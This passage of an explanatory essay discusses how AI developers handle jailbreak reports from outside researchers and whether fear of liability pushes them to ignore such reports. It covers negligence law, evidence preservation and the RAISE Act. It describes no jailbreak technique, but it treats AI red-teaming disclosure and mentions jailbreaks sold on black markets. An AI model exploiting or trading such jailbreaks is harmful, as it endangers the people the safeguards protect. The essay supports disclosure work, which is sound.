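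Treating researchers badly is risky for developers too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning of what can happen when vendors make legal threats or break good-faith promises. They also note Anthropic's concern that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel for reporting it.

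### Whether fear of lawsuits encourages silence

The legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave feared that companies would avoid documenting risks because the records could be used against them. A victim's lawyer could get a court order for the company's files, find a memo calling a jailbreak extremely dangerous, and ask why nobody fixed it. On this view, a company has less to explain later if it doesn't answer emails about such flaws.

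In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and an Anthropic spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism. This shows that OpenAI wanted protection from lawsuits, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report for fear of being sued. A developer could also ignore a report because its safety team is understaffed.

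Ignoring a warning can also make a company's legal position worse. A well-known American test for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the developer could block the jailbreak for $200,000, and without a fix there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so failing to fix the jailbreak would be negligent. Courts rarely calculate this literally, but they do ask what a company could have foreseen. Before the researcher's email, the developer might have argued that it had no reason to expect this attack. Afterwards it would struggle to do so.

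If a company doesn't answer a researcher, the researcher still has the sent email as evidence, and an automatic reply like the one SpaceXAI sent to Barton-Cooper helps prove that the email arrived. Companies can't safely delete records once they expect a lawsuit. The Next Web reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 US states demanded that evidence be preserved.

Fear of liability is therefore a poor reason to ignore a report, but it may well affect what staff write down. An engineer who has been told to be careful might leave out an estimate of how many people a jailbreak could harm, or give it only by phone. The people who later reproduce the attack, rate it or test the fix would then have less information.

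The reporting laws don't solve most of this problem. Victims can't sue under the RAISE Act itself, and IRMI notes that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. But the Act doesn't replace a company's duties under other laws, so an ordinary negligence claim remains possible. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but a court might still order a company to hand over its own copy.

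American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make things safer. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for AI developers, so that plaintiffs couldn't treat a prompt reply to a researcher, or a frank assessment of a jailbreak, as an admission of fault. The researcher's original report would still count as evidence, so the rule wouldn't protect a company that ignored it.
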